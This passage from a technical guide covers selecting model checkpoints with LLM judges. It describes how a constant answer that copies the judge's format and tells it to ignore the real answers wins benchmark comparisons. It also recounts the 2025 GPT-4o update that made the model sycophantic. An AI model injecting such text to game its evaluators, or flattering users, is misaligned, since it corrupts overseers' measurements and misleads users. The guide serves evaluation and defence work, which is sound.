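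*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training pairs for DPO, warns that results can depend on which judge labels the data and which one evaluates the model. It therefore reports a separate check of the model's capabilities alongside the preference scores.

### The constant-answer attack

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a win rate can be meaningless. It tested "null models" that gave the same answer to every prompt. Answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

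A more elaborate answer succeeded. It imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions and included an instruction to ignore the answers above, along with a fake task ("Output nothing") and two empty answers. The judge treated these as the real comparison. Swapping the order of the two answers gave no protection, because the fake answer was designed to win in either position. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The team then added a string of odd text, found by random search on a public set of prompts, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had 57.5%.

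The raw win rate was 76.9%. The adjustment for length, meant to make the benchmark harder to game, added almost ten points because the constant answer was short. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Some later judges resist simple versions of this attack. In Subramanian's tests, the note addressed to the judge rarely changed the verdicts of general language models, though it often changed those of some decision models. Text optimised against a judge is much harder to resist. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a test of 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 models, which found every type of judge vulnerable, more so on language tasks such as translation than on mathematics. The survey also describes reward models trained on examples of one known trick, in which an answer contains only the opening words of a solution. These models almost never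 accepted such answers, but that is little evidence of how they would handle tricks missing from their training data.

A developer can test the judge by adding a model to the pool that gives the same answer to every prompt. That model should lose nearly every comparison. With GPT-5.6 as a reasoning judge, the test costs about \$9 for 500 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Passing shows only that the judge rejects that particular answer, so someone should also read a sample of the winner's answers in every round.

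### When users' own votes choose the wrong model

Human judgment prevents many of these failures, but a developer can measure human preferences correctly and still choose a bad model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

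According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The evidence before the launch was mostly favourable:

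| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions should outweigh the quantitative results. It launched the update, completing the release on 25 April, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began returning users to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

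Correcting for judge error would not have helped, because the votes probably reflected what users liked at the time. A person may enjoy an answer that endorses a bad plan and regret it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

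OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in its user trials, so a model that had learned to earn approval was likely to do well in them. OpenAI published no win rates and called its account of the causes an early assessment, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also promised more ways for users to test models before release.

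### Other ways to choose a checkpoint

Some developers avoid a pairwise judge altogether. Three recent rules use signals that training already provides:

| Rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward on new prompts | New answers from every checkpoint | Repeats the training judge's errors |
| Preference margin on validation pairs | Probabilities for existing answers | Ignores what the model would actually write |
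| Reward on uncertain training questions | Training logs only | Depends on few questions and on a reliable reward |

*PragReST*, which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses the first rule, with 600 new questions and a checkpoint from every training step. It breaks exact ties in favor of the later checkpoint because that one has had more training. This makes sense while the reward is reliable, but the earlier checkpoint is safer if the policy may be exploiting the judge. The judge matched human labels on 80 of 100 examples, so a policy would have ample opportunity to exploit its errors.

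Tamine and colleagues use the second rule. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, they compute

$$m=\left[\bar\ell_\pi(y^+)-\bar\ell_\rho(y^+)\right]-\left[\bar\ell_\pi(y^-)-\bar\ell_\rho(y^-)\right],$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $\pi$ is the checkpoint and $\rho$ is the model from which the stage began. They keep the checkpoint with a positive margin on the largest share of validation pairs. Ties go to the one with the greater improvement in preference accuracy, then to the one with the larger average margin. They reserve a tenth of the data for the final evaluation and never use it to choose checkpoints.

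The rule takes little compute because the models don't generate any answers, but it misses the same failures as the DPO loss. It would give a perfect score to the policy in the earlier example that learned to write mostly terrible answers, because the validation pairs would contain only the good and mediocre ones.

Nguyen and colleagues use the third rule. They rank the training questions from the 100 steps before each checkpoint by the model's certainty, measured as the average log-probability per token of its answers. The checkpoint's score is its average reward on the few per cent of questions where the model was least certain. They reason that success on hard questions is better evidence of general ability than success on easy ones.

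On three training datasets, each with 12 combinations of model and test, this rule found the best or tied-best checkpoint in six, nine and five cases. Selecting by reward on separate validation questions did so in four cases on the first dataset and none on the second. These results need some caution because, with eight questions per step, the top 3% of a 100-step window is only 24 questions. The researchers also tuned that percentage on MATH-500, one of the four tests in the comparison. The method assumes that the reward is right, which is reasonable for mathematics but not for a judge's opinion of an essay.

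Pairwise judging would only add cost and errors where an answer key or a thorough set of tests can check every answer. But the check has to cover what users want. Tests can confirm that a program works without showing whether anyone can maintain it, and a correct final answer may come with a confusing explanation. When tasks are mixed, the developer can count correct answers where there is a key and use win rates for the rest, reporting the two separately so that a decline in advice is visible even if mathematics improves.

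### Checks that can overrule the winner

A win rate lets many small improvements outweigh a rare disaster, so serious failures need a veto instead of a deduction. OpenAI's account of its release process and the changes after April 2025 suggest most of this list:

| Check | Reason to reject the winner |
|---|---|
| Misuse | It helps malicious users do harm more readily |
| High-stakes advice | It answers dangerously about suicide or health |
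| Dangerous capabilities | It could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Honesty and behaviour | It flatters, deceives or invents facts more often |
| Core skills | It has lost ability in mathematics, code or another task with checkable answers |
| Expert reading | Experienced testers find a problem that no test measures |

Before the GPT-4o case, OpenAI used tests of made-up facts and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

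Rare failures take many prompts to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of relevant prompts, a test of 100 such prompts has a 37% chance of missing the problem. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer requires about 300 prompts.

Model judges can't be the only safeguard, so people should also read the answers on the most serious topics, including some that the judge has marked as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that safety judges make more mistakes on attacks and on answers from unfamiliar models, and each new candidate is somewhat unfamiliar. It also cites a 2025 test in which optimised attacks could make judges pass every harmful answer as safe.

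When selection is repeated, the developer should set limits on lost skills against the fixed reference model, not only against the parent. If the rule allows a drop of up to two points from the parent, ten rounds that each lose 1.5 points will all pass, and the final model will be 15 points worse. The developer should also hold back some safety and behaviour tests until release, because a veto that runs in every round selects for candidates that pass its tests, whether or not they are safe.
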